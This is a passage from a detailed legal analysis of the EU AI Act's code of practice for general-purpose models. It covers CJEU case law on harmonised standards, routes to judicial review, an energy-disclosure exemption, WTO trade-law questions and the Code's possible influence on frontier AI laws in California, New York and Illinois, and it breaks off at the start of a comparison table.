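The first of the two main rulings on harmonised standards, *James Elliott* (2016), began with cracks in a youth centre in Dublin. The contractor, James Elliott Construction, blamed the crushed stone that Irish Asphalt had supplied. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the harmonised standard that covered such stone. The Court of Justice first had to decide whether it could answer, because a private association had written the standard and the Court interprets only EU law.

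The EU Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, because the standard puts an EU act into practice, the Commission initiates and supervises its drafting, and publication gives it legal effects. But the Court held that the standard did not bind Irish judges deciding whether a seller had broken its contract. An AI company that follows a harmonised standard would therefore be in a stronger position against the authorities, though a dissatisfied customer could still sue it.

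In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sell them. A lower EU court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that the public interest in people being able to read the law that governs them outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court did not decide whether standards can have copyright protection, and it did not order the bodies to give them away. The Commission published the Code free of charge, so this problem did not arise.

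When a standard counts as part of EU law, the people it affects benefit, because a court can settle what a clause means throughout the EU and people can ask the Commission for a text they would otherwise have to buy. But this status also led the Commission to check drafts more strictly after 2016, and industry complained about delays. It also makes the question of who writes standards more legally sensitive. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court limited the power of EU institutions to delegate broad discretion to outside bodies. The Court has not said how far that limit applies to standards committees, or to experts whom the Commission appoints to write a code.

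The reasoning in *James Elliott* fits the Code reasonably well. The Code puts the AI Act into practice, and the AI Office closely supervised its drafting. It also has legal effect, though a weaker one than a standard has. The co-writer of the copyright chapter believes that the adequacy assessment made the Code part of EU law. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

### Who could take the Code to court

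Signatories have little reason to sue over a code they chose to sign and are free to leave. A dispute over whether xAI could sign only one chapter is also unlikely, because xAI got what it wanted and the Commission accepted the signature. The Court of Justice could decide whether Article 56 allows selective signing, but only if someone with an interest in the answer brought a case.

A company that refused the Code, such as Meta, has more reason to object. It could have asked the EU courts to annul the adequacy assessment, but it would have had to show that the assessment had binding legal effects and directly concerned the company. The EU treaties don't allow this kind of action against opinions. The assessment helped signatories but imposed no new duty on Meta, so the judges might well have rejected the case without examining the Code. The deadline of about two months passed in autumn 2025.

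Authors, environmental groups and other members of the public would have faced the same obstacles. Member states and the European Parliament do not need to show that a measure concerns them directly, but they must meet the same deadline, and they too can challenge only measures with binding effects.

The most likely case is an appeal against a fine. Article 101 of the Act lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase any fine that the Commission imposes on a provider of general-purpose models. If the Commission fined a non-signatory for releasing a frontier model without outside testing, the company could argue that only the Code requires such testing and that the Commission had punished it for ignoring a voluntary text. The judges would then have to decide what Article 55 requires.

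A private dispute could also bring the Code before the Court of Justice, as happened with the standard in *James Elliott*. If a songwriter sued a developer over lyrics that its model reproduced, the developer might cite its compliance with the copyright chapter. The national court could then ask the Court of Justice what the chapter means and perhaps whether it is valid. In 2021 the Court accepted a comparable request about guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which a French banking association had challenged. The guidelines were not binding, so nobody could seek their annulment directly, but the Court still examined whether the authority had exceeded its powers and found that it had not.

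These routes are slow and depend on a fine or a suitable private dispute. Until there is one, the main legal objection to the Code is likely to remain untested.

### Did the Code go beyond the Act?

Martin Ebers set out that objection on Verfassungsblog in April 2025, when the third draft was the latest text. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that implementing acts may not amend or supplement the law they implement, even on minor points. Ebers assumed that the Commission would have to approve the Code by implementing act, and concluded that it could not validly do so unless it removed any duties the Code added to the AI Act.

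Ebers gave three examples of added duties, and two of them survived in the final text.

| Third draft | Final Code | Possible basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| External assessment of systemic risk before release | External model evaluations, with two exceptions | Article 55: evaluations that reflect the state of the art |
| Reasonable efforts to find out whether crawlers that collected third-party data had obeyed website opt-outs | Dropped | Article 53: a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
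| Reasonable efforts to limit repeated infringing output, and a ban on infringing uses in the model's terms | Kept, now with "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards | The same policy duty in Article 53 |

The wording of the Act supports Ebers on external evaluators. Article 55 requires evaluations but does not require that outsiders carry them out. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", which suggests that providers may choose either.

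A defender of the Code can answer that the choice is not entirely free, because the evaluation must reflect the state of the art. If the best available practice includes outside testers, a provider that relies only on its own staff may fall short of Article 55. The Code's two exceptions make this answer more convincing, because they allow internal testing alone in some cases. But the answer depends on what good practice is at a given time, and it does not show that internal testing can never be enough.

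The duty to limit infringing output is easier to defend. Ebers objected that EU copyright law does not make a developer responsible for what others do with its model. But Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law in general, and a model that reproduces protected songs could put its own developer in breach. The duty to ban infringing uses in the terms of use has a weaker basis, because it concerns customers' conduct, but it places very little burden on a developer.

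Ebers's argument is weaker still because the Commission never adopted an implementing act, the power whose limits Ebers described, and the Code remains optional. Companies may promise more than the law requires, which *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* considers a legitimate purpose of a code, alongside explaining legal duties and developing best practice. But the paper warns that companies will stop offering extra commitments if the Commission enforces them like legal duties. It suggests explicitly separating the two, or protecting companies from penalties if they try in good faith to keep their extra promises.

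The final Code does not label its measures in this way, so the objection still partly holds. It would be strongest if the AI Office required companies that had refused the Code to follow every measure in it, because no legislator has agreed to such a duty.

### When the Code asks for less than the Act

Under the Act, a provider's technical documentation must include the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. A provider that does not know the figure can base it on the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

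The documentation form in the Code's transparency chapter asks for the same information but contains an exemption. According to the Green Software Foundation, which promotes lower-carbon software, providers may leave out the figure if they lack "critical information" from the company that supplied their computing power or hardware. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company might know how many chips it used and for how long, but not how much electricity they consumed. It can estimate the figure under the Act from the computing it used, but the Code might allow it to leave the figure out if the cloud company withholds the data.

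Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act's passage, noticed the exemption before the Code took effect. In *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 29 July that Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to fix the problem in its adequacy assessment. Three days later the Commission and the Board found the Code adequate, with the exemption still in it.

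Lagodinsky then complained to Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, arguing that the exemption violated the binding text of the Act and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). Anjinho opened inquiry 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*).

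The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. Anjinho asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual elements, and to answer the complaint about energy reporting. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* records that she also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code by implementing act. The legislators abolished that approval route in July 2026, before the inquiry ended.

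The Commission has a point about amendments. If officials could rewrite clauses after the chairs had finished, the drafters' independence would mean little, and companies could ask officials for changes that the experts had refused. But the Commission can assess clauses without rewriting them, and it has to compare individual clauses with individual duties to judge whether a code covers the Act's duties. It could have told the chairs that the exemption was incompatible with the Act and withheld approval of the transparency chapter until they removed it. The Commission also lets companies sign individual chapters, which fits poorly with its claim that it must judge the text as a whole.

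The exemption does not cancel the legal duty, because a voluntary code cannot override the Act. The AI Office could still ask a signatory for an estimate. But the Commission's enforcement for signatories focuses on adherence to the Code, and a provider that uses the exemption is adhering to it. Lagodinsky may therefore be right about the practical effect.

Anjinho has since closed the inquiry. On 8 October 2026, she announced that she had encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). This puts some public pressure on the Commission but does not change the Code. The Ombudsman can issue recommendations but cannot enforce them, as the environmental law group ClientEarth points out. The same limit applies to her separate request for more openness about AI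 standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Digital Watch reports that the Commission has paid for a study on measuring AI's energy use, which should contribute to a measurement framework for the Act and possibly an energy label. This may lead to better data, and a common method would make it harder for providers to argue that they cannot estimate their energy use, but the form would still contain the exemption.

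If the same mistake appeared in a harmonised standard, Parliament as a whole or any member state could file a formal objection, and the Commission could restrict the reference so that the faulty clause brought no legal benefit. Legislators could add a similar procedure to Article 56. The Commission could then declare that a particular clause does not help a provider demonstrate compliance, without rewriting the code, and signatories could still rely on the rest. The procedure would apply after adoption, so it would not delay the first version. A government could also use it to object to the external evaluation measure if it thought that measure went beyond the Act.

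## Trade law and its preference for international standards

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed that their technical rules should not obstruct trade more than necessary. Foreign governments can bring a WTO complaint against the Code if they think it breaks this commitment, but companies and citizens cannot. WTO law also favours rules based on international standards, which gives consensus standards an advantage regardless of how well they protect the public.

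Trade law prefers international standards because differing national rules cost money. Suppose the EU, South Korea and Brazil each required a test of a model's cyber abilities, but with different attack tools and reporting formats. A developer would have to test the same model three times without making it any safer. A large company could absorb the expense, but a small one might give up two of the markets. The WTO secretariat's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) argues that international standards reduce such costs, particularly for small companies, and let regulators learn from each other's experience.

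### What the TBT Agreement requires

The most important text is the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), which covers trade in goods. It defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document that lays down a product's characteristics or the related methods of producing it. A standard is a voluntary document from a recognised body that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. A note to the definition extends the agreement to documents that are not based on consensus, so an expert-drafted code could qualify as a standard.

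Article 2.4 sets out the preference for international standards. When a government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, the government must use the standard as a basis for the regulation. It may depart from the standard only if following it would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as public safety or national security.

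Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a technical regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the objectives named in the agreement and accords with the relevant international standards. The complainant then has to prove otherwise. This presumption does not extend to voluntary standards, as da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) notes in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*.

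The agreement does not list the bodies that can write an international standard. In 2000, the committee of WTO members that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for developing such standards. Nobody has presented the Code as an international standard, and judged by these principles it is far from being one.

| Principle | What it requires | How the Code was drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Public drafts and time to comment | Three public drafts, none after March 2025 |
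| Openness | Membership open to bodies from all WTO members | Some foreign participants, but an EU office chose them |
| Impartiality and consensus | No favoured supplier or country, and an effort to reach consensus | The chairs decided, and providers had better access |
| Effectiveness and relevance | A response to real regulatory and technical needs | Written specifically for frontier models |
| Coherence | No duplication of other international bodies' work | Little to duplicate on frontier safety |
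| Development dimension | Help for developing countries to take part | No formal role for them |

The openness principle can exclude texts that many governments support. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, considered an international agreement on protecting dolphins from tuna fishing. It held that the agreement's members were not an international standardising body, because other countries could join only by invitation. The same reasoning would probably exclude the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries adopted in 2023.

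### Is a model a good or a service?

Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so a company like Meta would have to persuade the US government to act. If the United States then argued that the EU should have used an international standard instead of the Code, it would have to win on five questions.

| Question | Settled | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model a good? | Yes, when it is built into a car or a robot | Models that people use online or download |
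| Is the Code mandatory? | A rule can be mandatory even if sellers can avoid it | Whether advantages for signatories are enough |
| Is there a relevant international standard? | It must come from a body open to all WTO members | Whether a general AI standard is relevant to frontier safety |
| Did the EU use it as a basis? | A rule that contradicts the standard fails | Whether a rule that adds requirements also fails |
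| Would the standard have worked? | The complainant has to show that it would | What evidence would be enough for AI |

The TBT Agreement applies to an AI model only if the model counts as a good rather than a service. Sekine (2024), in a working paper on the AI Act and trade law, sees no controversy about treating AI inside physical products as a good. But most people use frontier models through a website or an API, which looks much more like a service. Models that anyone can download fall somewhere in between.

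WTO members have debated for many years how to classify software delivered online and have not settled the question. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that treating generative AI as goods in general is untenable. Ko (고, 2026), an official at South Korea's trade ministry, adds in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that the TBT Agreement was designed for tangible products with fixed characteristics. Ko sees AI's tendency to change as a basic difficulty in applying the agreement.

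The EU notified the proposed AI Act to the TBT committee in 2021, and other members later raised it there as a trade concern. The notification would help the United States argue that the EU itself saw a connection with goods, but it would not bind the judges. According to Sekine, however, the EU agrees with countries that apply the services rules even when a company could supply the same service as a physical product.

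### Is the Code mandatory?

If the judges accepted that a model was a good, they would next ask whether the Code was a technical regulation. The most useful precedent is *US–Tuna II*, the same 2012 dispute over dolphins. US law let companies sell tuna without a dolphin-safe label, but a company that mentioned dolphins on its label had to meet the official US conditions. When Mexico complained, the United States replied that the scheme was voluntary because nobody needed the label to sell tuna. One of the three panellists who first heard the case agreed.

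The WTO's Appellate Body did not accept that the conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe" were voluntary. It pointed out that the conditions were in legislation, were enforced with penalties, and covered the whole subject. A company had no other lawful way to tell customers that its tuna was dolphin-safe.

The judges would probably find that the Code is not a technical regulation, because it is not legislation, carries no penalties of its own and leaves companies other ways to comply with the AI Act.

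The United States could ask the judges to consider the Code together with the AI Act and the Commission's guidelines, much as the Appellate Body considered the tuna law together with its regulations and a court ruling. It could also point to the extra scrutiny that non-signatories may face, and to signs that the AI Office expects them to match the Code's three chapters anyway. In the tuna case, Brazil warned that governments could escape the agreement by calling a scheme voluntary even when it distorted competition. The United States would have to make a similar argument, although it argued for a narrow reading of "mandatory" in 2012.

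The United States could challenge Article 55 of the AI Act instead, since its duties are plainly mandatory. But its requirement of an "adequate level" of cybersecurity is too general to conflict with most standards. The details that might conflict are in the Code, which companies can refuse to sign.

Some of those details may not concern products. In a 2014 dispute over EU restrictions on seal products, the Appellate Body held that rules about who hunted a seal and why did not lay down product characteristics. The Code's rules on which executives monitor risk could fall outside the definition for a similar reason. Rules on testing the model are easier to connect to the product.

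Even if the Code is voluntary, the TBT Agreement might still require its drafters to use international standards. An annex to the Agreement requires standardising bodies to do so on much the same terms as Article 2.4. The annex clearly covers the usual national bodies, but it is uncertain whether it covers the AI Office and the experts it appointed.

### Is there an international standard to follow?

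ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. By August 2024 it had published 31 standards and was developing 36 more, according to da Fonseca Azevedo. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, is the most likely candidate for this complaint. ISO and IEC accept national members from around the world, so the openness principle should not be an obstacle.

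The relevance of ISO/IEC 42001 is more doubtful, because nothing in it is specific to systemic risk. A bank with a small chatbot can use it, as can a frontier developer. The United States would lose on this point if the judges required a standard on the same subject as the Code. If they accepted any standard on managing AI risk, they would have to compare ISO/IEC 42001 with the Code.

In *EC–Sardines*, Peru challenged an EU rule that reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species of fish, found mainly in European waters. Peru caught a different species in the Pacific, and an international food standard allowed it to sell that fish as sardines if the name included an addition, such as "Pacific sardines". The Appellate Body ruled against the EU in 2002, holding that the EU had not used the standard as a basis for its rule because the rule contradicted it.

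The Code and ISO/IEC 42001 do not contradict each other in this way. A company could follow the standard's method for managing risk and also test for the four risks the Code makes compulsory. But the Appellate Body also expected a very close relationship between a rule and its basis. The United States could argue that compatibility is not enough, because almost any two sensible texts on risk management are compatible.

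Even if the Code departed from the standard, the United States would still have to show that the standard was effective and appropriate. An effective standard must be able to achieve the government's objectives, and an appropriate one must be suitable for doing so. Peru succeeded because a label such as "Pacific sardines" told shoppers what they were buying. ISO/IEC 42001 requires neither tests for cyber offence nor protection against a specified kind of attacker, so the EU could reasonably argue that the standard would not prevent large-scale harm.

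The EU could even quote the United States, which argued in the tuna case that governments may decide how fully to achieve an objective. The main weakness of this defence is that the Code also lets companies choose their own risk tiers. If the EU argued that ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies too much discretion, the United States could point to the same discretion in the Code. The EU would do better to rely on measures found only in the Code, such as external evaluation and incident deadlines.

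### Complaints that need no international standard

A complaint could also succeed under other articles of the TBT Agreement, such as Article 2.2, which prohibits technical regulations from restricting trade more than necessary to achieve their objective. The United States might propose a less restrictive alternative, such as accepting safety evaluations already reviewed by American authorities. The EU could answer that the Act already lets a company propose another method, including one it uses in its home country.

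Procedure may be a weaker point for the EU. When no relevant international standard exists, members must notify other governments of a planned technical regulation that may significantly affect trade, early enough to take their comments into account. Except in urgent cases, they must also leave a reasonable interval, normally at least six months, before the rules take effect. The duties that the Code supports began to apply about three weeks after the Code came out. The EU could reply that the Act had set that date a year earlier and that the Code created no new duties.

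These procedural rules apply only if the Code is a technical regulation, but the EU could have voluntarily used the committee to inform other governments either way. According to the WTO, Kenya notified the committee of a national code of practice on AI in April 2024. Discussing the EU's Code there early might have brought out foreign objections while the chairs were still drafting it.

### The services route

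If the judges treated the model as a service, the United States would rely on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Each WTO member lists the services it has opened to foreign suppliers. The EU's list includes computer services, and the United States would argue that online access to a model is a computer service.

Sekine explains that under Article VI of GATS, which covers domestic regulation, a member's licensing rules and technical standards for services on its list must not be more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. GATS does not define technical standards, but WTO negotiators have used the term for measures that set out a service's characteristics or how a company supplies it. Sekine thinks this could cover the AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. The Code's testing and security measures might also fit, although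 they are voluntary.

A complainant under Article VI:5 must also show that the rule undermines the EU's commitment in a way nobody could reasonably have expected when the EU made it. The requirement about expectations may help the United States, since hardly anyone in the 1990s expected rules on frontier AI. Showing that the Code undermines the commitment would be harder, because a company can refuse to sign the Code and still supply its model.

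This route gives almost no preference to international standards. Under the same provision, judges must take account of relevant international standards that the member itself applies, but the member does not have to base its rules on one. If the EU does not apply ISO/IEC 42001 to frontier models, the standard is of little help to the United States. In 2021 about 70 WTO members, including the EU and the United States, agreed on fuller rules for services. These rules encourage open and transparent processes for writing technical standards but do not require consensus.

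The reference to the quality of the service could cause the EU more trouble. A model that helps a criminal attack a hospital may still serve its user well, so safeguards against this are not obviously about quality. The EU would probably fall back on Article XIV of GATS, which permits measures necessary for purposes such as public order, health and safety. Judges would weigh the importance of the objective, how much the measure contributed to it and how far it restricted trade, and consider whether a less restrictive alternative was available. Sekine considers this necessity requirement the biggest hurdle for the AI Act but concludes that the Act can be consistent with WTO law.

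Another article, *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024), finds that the Act's bans on certain AI practices may conflict with both agreements. This is weak evidence against the Code, because a ban restricts trade far more than a code that companies may refuse. The Code would probably survive a complaint under either agreement. A complainant would have the best chance by challenging how the AI Office treats companies that did not sign.

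Even a successful WTO complaint might achieve little. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal to this body, which prevents the panel's ruling from becoming binding. The EU and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them.

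### Would a harmonised standard do better?

A harmonised standard that copied an ISO/IEC text would be easier to defend under trade law than the Code. Da Fonseca Azevedo explains that JTC 21 adopts international standards where it considers them suitable and writes its own to meet European needs and support EU law. Where it copies a text, a foreign company may be able to use the same compliance work in several markets.

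A harmonised standard that departed from the ISO/IEC text would lose most of this advantage, because consensus among the European members of CEN and CENELEC does not make a standard international. If another government complained, the EU would have to defend the departure much as it would defend the Code. EN 18286 could face such a complaint, since the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules. The EU's explanation that the two texts have different objectives is a good answer under Article 2.4, but a complainant could ask why the committee did not keep the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 that fitted.

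A harmonised standard might be slightly closer to a technical regulation than the Code is, because the presumption of conformity puts companies that ignore the standard at a larger disadvantage than those that refuse the Code. But companies that ignore the standard may still comply in another way, so it is probably not a technical regulation either.

American critics have objected to the EU's approach to standards as well as to the Code. *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023), from the US technology think tank ITIF, accused the EU of wanting to ignore international standard-setting and the related trade law. Its main example was common specifications, the technical rules that the Commission can write itself. The accusation is overstated for the AI Act's standards, because JTC 21 works with ISO and IEC on some of them. It fits common specifications better, and it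 could also apply to a code that the Commission organises without an international body.

### The American objections

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission and several European governments to complain about the draft Code. The mission said the EU should not adopt the text in its current form, Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. The mission called the Code "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. A Commission spokesman confirmed receipt of the letter in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025).

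The Code is not compulsory, although Bloomberg's story described it as a rulebook that would "compel" developers to follow stricter standards. Whether it is compulsory would matter a great deal in a WTO case. The letter was diplomatic pressure and did not start a formal dispute.

American companies did not all share their government's position. In May, an AI Office official told Euronews that US companies' attitude to the Code did not seem to have changed since President Trump took office (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). Most of the large US developers signed that summer. The letter did not stop the Commission from publishing the Code in July. The public cannot tell whether the letter softened the text, because the last public draft came out before the Commission received it.

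The dispute has since moved to EU digital rules more generally. In August 2025 the EU and the United States issued a joint statement promising to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In December the US Trade Representative threatened to restrict European service companies over EU rules and fines, and named Mistral AI, which had signed the Code, among possible targets. These later complaints, like Trump's tariff threat of July 2026, were mostly about rules for online platforms, competition and taxes.

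An international standard would offer only limited protection against such pressure. A US administration that considers a safety duty too expensive is unlikely to drop its objection just because ISO agreed on the wording. But a standard might help the EU with other governments, because the EU could use it to show that it had not designed the rules to favour European companies.

### Fragmentation, or a first draft for others

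A regional code can also fragment the rules without breaking any trade agreement. If every large market writes its own code, companies will pay for overlapping tests and regulators will struggle to compare the results. WTO members have warned that fragmented AI rules could block some of the technology's benefits and undermine public trust in it. Small companies and developing countries would probably suffer most, because they have the fewest staff to handle several sets of rules.

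The AI Act takes some account of this risk. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes "taking into account international approaches". This duty is weaker than the one in Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, because the drafters can consider an approach and then reject it. Article 40 similarly instructs participants in European standardisation to consider existing international standards, but only those consistent with EU values and interests.

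Trade agreements could bring countries' AI rules closer together, but Sekine noted in 2024 that the EU had left AI provisions out of its free trade agreements and preferred broad clauses protecting each side's right to regulate. These clauses protect the Code from some foreign objections but also protect foreign rules that differ from it.

Defenders of the Code can reply that there was no international standard for frontier safety for it to replace. Waiting for one would have kept the rules uniform but left developers' duties vague. A regional text can also become the starting point for an international standard, as a British quality management standard did for ISO 9001.

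This reply is convincing as of July 2025, but it will weaken if an international text appears and the EU keeps its own version without good reason. Companies that have built their procedures around the Code might then prefer to keep it, even if a common text would be cheaper for new competitors.

Some parts of the Code would also be easier to share than others. The WTO reports that some scholars doubt countries with different values can agree on standards that involve ethical or social values, while others think agreement is possible on definitions and widely shared principles. Protection against model theft and a common format for reporting test results should be relatively easy to agree on, because governments with very different values want both. A common list of unacceptable harms would be harder, and the EU itself has not settled whether discrimination belongs on it.

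Governments can reduce duplicate testing before they agree on common rules. In a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts the other's test results even though their rules differ. The WTO cites a study finding that these agreements tend to raise the value of exports by 15% to 40%. That figure comes from trade in general and is weak evidence about frontier AI, where testing methods are still immature. But if the AI Office relied on a cyber evaluation by a qualified American or Korean laboratory, the developer would not have to repeat it for Europe, and the EU could still decide for itself whether the result was acceptable.

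## Whether the EU Code shaped later frontier AI rules elsewhere

If governments elsewhere had studied the Code and adopted its measures or drafting process, that would be good evidence that it is a good template, because they had no stake in defending it. Three American states have enacted frontier AI laws since July 2025: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Like the Code's safety chapter, these laws require large developers to document how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities. Chatham House predicted in August 2025 that the Code would "likely have a global impact", but noted a lively debate about how far other countries will copy EU rules on AI.

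### Telling influence from resemblance

The Code influenced a later rule if the rule would have been different without it. Four kinds of event can look alike to outside observers, who need different evidence to identify each one.

| What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Legislators copied content from the Code | The measure appears after the Code or its drafts, shares wording or an unusual detail, and lawmakers name the source |
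| A government copied the drafting method | An official decision to have independent experts write a code under a general law |
| Both texts descend from a common source | An older document contains the same measure |
| Companies apply one compliance system worldwide | Company documents that use the Code's procedures in several markets, and changes in practice after July 2025 |

Later rules elsewhere may resemble the Code without being influenced by it if both drew on a common source. Companies' worldwide compliance with the Code shows that it influenced them, but not that any legislator thought it worth copying. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules to other markets. The term covers influence on both companies and legislators, so people can agree that the effect exists while meaning different things.

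The most useful evidence that the Code influenced a foreign law is an unusual detail found in both. A shared mention of testing shows little, because almost any law on AI risk will mention it. But if a foreign law repeated the €1 million budget that the Code assumes for its minimum attacker, it would be hard to think of another source.

### What existed before the Code

Most of the outline of the Code's safety chapter existed before the Code. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, in September 2023. OpenAI released a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

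Later that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They promised not to develop or release a model if they could not do so. They also promised to explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks. Meta signed in Seoul and later refused to sign the Code, so the Code may not have influenced a Meta policy that resembles it.

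California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, about six weeks before the Code's chairs published their first draft. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the successor bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, and an outside auditor. It would also have protected whistleblowers, and fines for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

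Prović (2025), in the policy brief *From Code to Compliance*, argues that the Code was designed more to give legal weight to norms already emerging internationally than to export new rules. Prović works at the AI Office and has no obvious reason to play down the Code's originality. Prović finds that the Code's additions were mostly templates, timelines and formal structures, along with a link to an enforceable law. If the Code shaped American law, the borrowing should be visible in those features.

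### How California arrived at SB 53

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| November 2024 | First draft of the Code |
| March 2025 | Third draft of the Code |
| June 2025 | California's expert report; New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 8 July 2025 | Amended SB 53 already contains most of its main duties |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 5 September 2025 | Last major amendments to SB 53 |
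| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| March 2026 | New York's governor signs the amended RAISE Act |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |

Two days before the Code came out, SB 53 already required large developers to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. The protocol had to cover testing, safeguards, outside assessors, cybersecurity and the developer's own use of its models. Developers also had to report critical incidents within 15 days. The final Code cannot be the source of these provisions, though its public drafts could have been.

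The best evidence for European influence is a sentence in the analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 16 July. It names the EU AI Act as an inspiration for the bill, along with SB 1047 and the report of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. The passage concerns which developers the law should cover. The committee noted that California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations was ten times the EU's, and the expert report had pointed out that the Act gives regulators flexibility in designating models. This shows a modest influence from the Act. The committee's September analysis credits the Act again but does not mention the Code, which had been public for two months.

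The bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project and its allies, named other sources. In a letter reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), they trace the main duties to the expert report and say the safety protocols are in line with companies' voluntary commitments. They also say some required contents mirror the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard of what developers disclose. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the legislators also acknowledge industry's contribution, finding that the major developers had already made published frameworks a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough.

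At least one person, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, worked on both documents, as a lead writer of the California report and a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter. People like Bommasani could have carried ideas in either direction without any legislator reading the Code, and such exchanges rarely leave a record.

The timing is most consistent with influence from the Code for two amendments that the committee proposed on 16 July. One required developers to disclose the capability thresholds they use, and the other required annual outside audits from 2030. The Code, published six days earlier, also has risk tiers and outside evaluators. However, the committee attributed both changes to the California report, and companies had already promised thresholds in Seoul. In September, the legislature removed the audit requirement in response to opponents' concerns but kept the threshold requirement.

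### What copying looks like

New York's RAISE Act shows that copying another jurisdiction's rules can leave a lot of evidence. The state legislature passed the act in June 2025. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for the developers with the heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

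The two laws also share wording. SB 53 includes the finding that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats it with one conjunction changed. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes Governor Hochul as saying that the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework". The dates, the text and Hochul's statement all point to California's law as the source.

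Illinois also drew on California's law. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follows California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that all three states use "the same core regulatory template". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom had offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. Two of them used it.

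Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also lists parts of the EU AI Act among the frameworks Illinois built on. This is little evidence of what legislators took from the Code, because it is a law firm's description of similar rules and it names the Act rather than the Code.

A different Illinois bill refers to the Code much more directly. It focuses on "critical harm", while SB 315 uses California's term "catastrophic risk". A developer with a substantially similar safety protocol would count as complying with one of the bill's duties if it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which must mean the Code's safety chapter or a successor. An agreement with a federal agency could serve the same purpose.

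This clause would recognise the Code without copying any of it, and would give the Code a stronger legal effect in Illinois than it has in Europe. One bill is slight evidence of influence on American law, but it shows that someone drafting legislation in Illinois knew the Code and thought it demanding enough to substitute for a state's own rule.

### The rules side by side

| | The Code's safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
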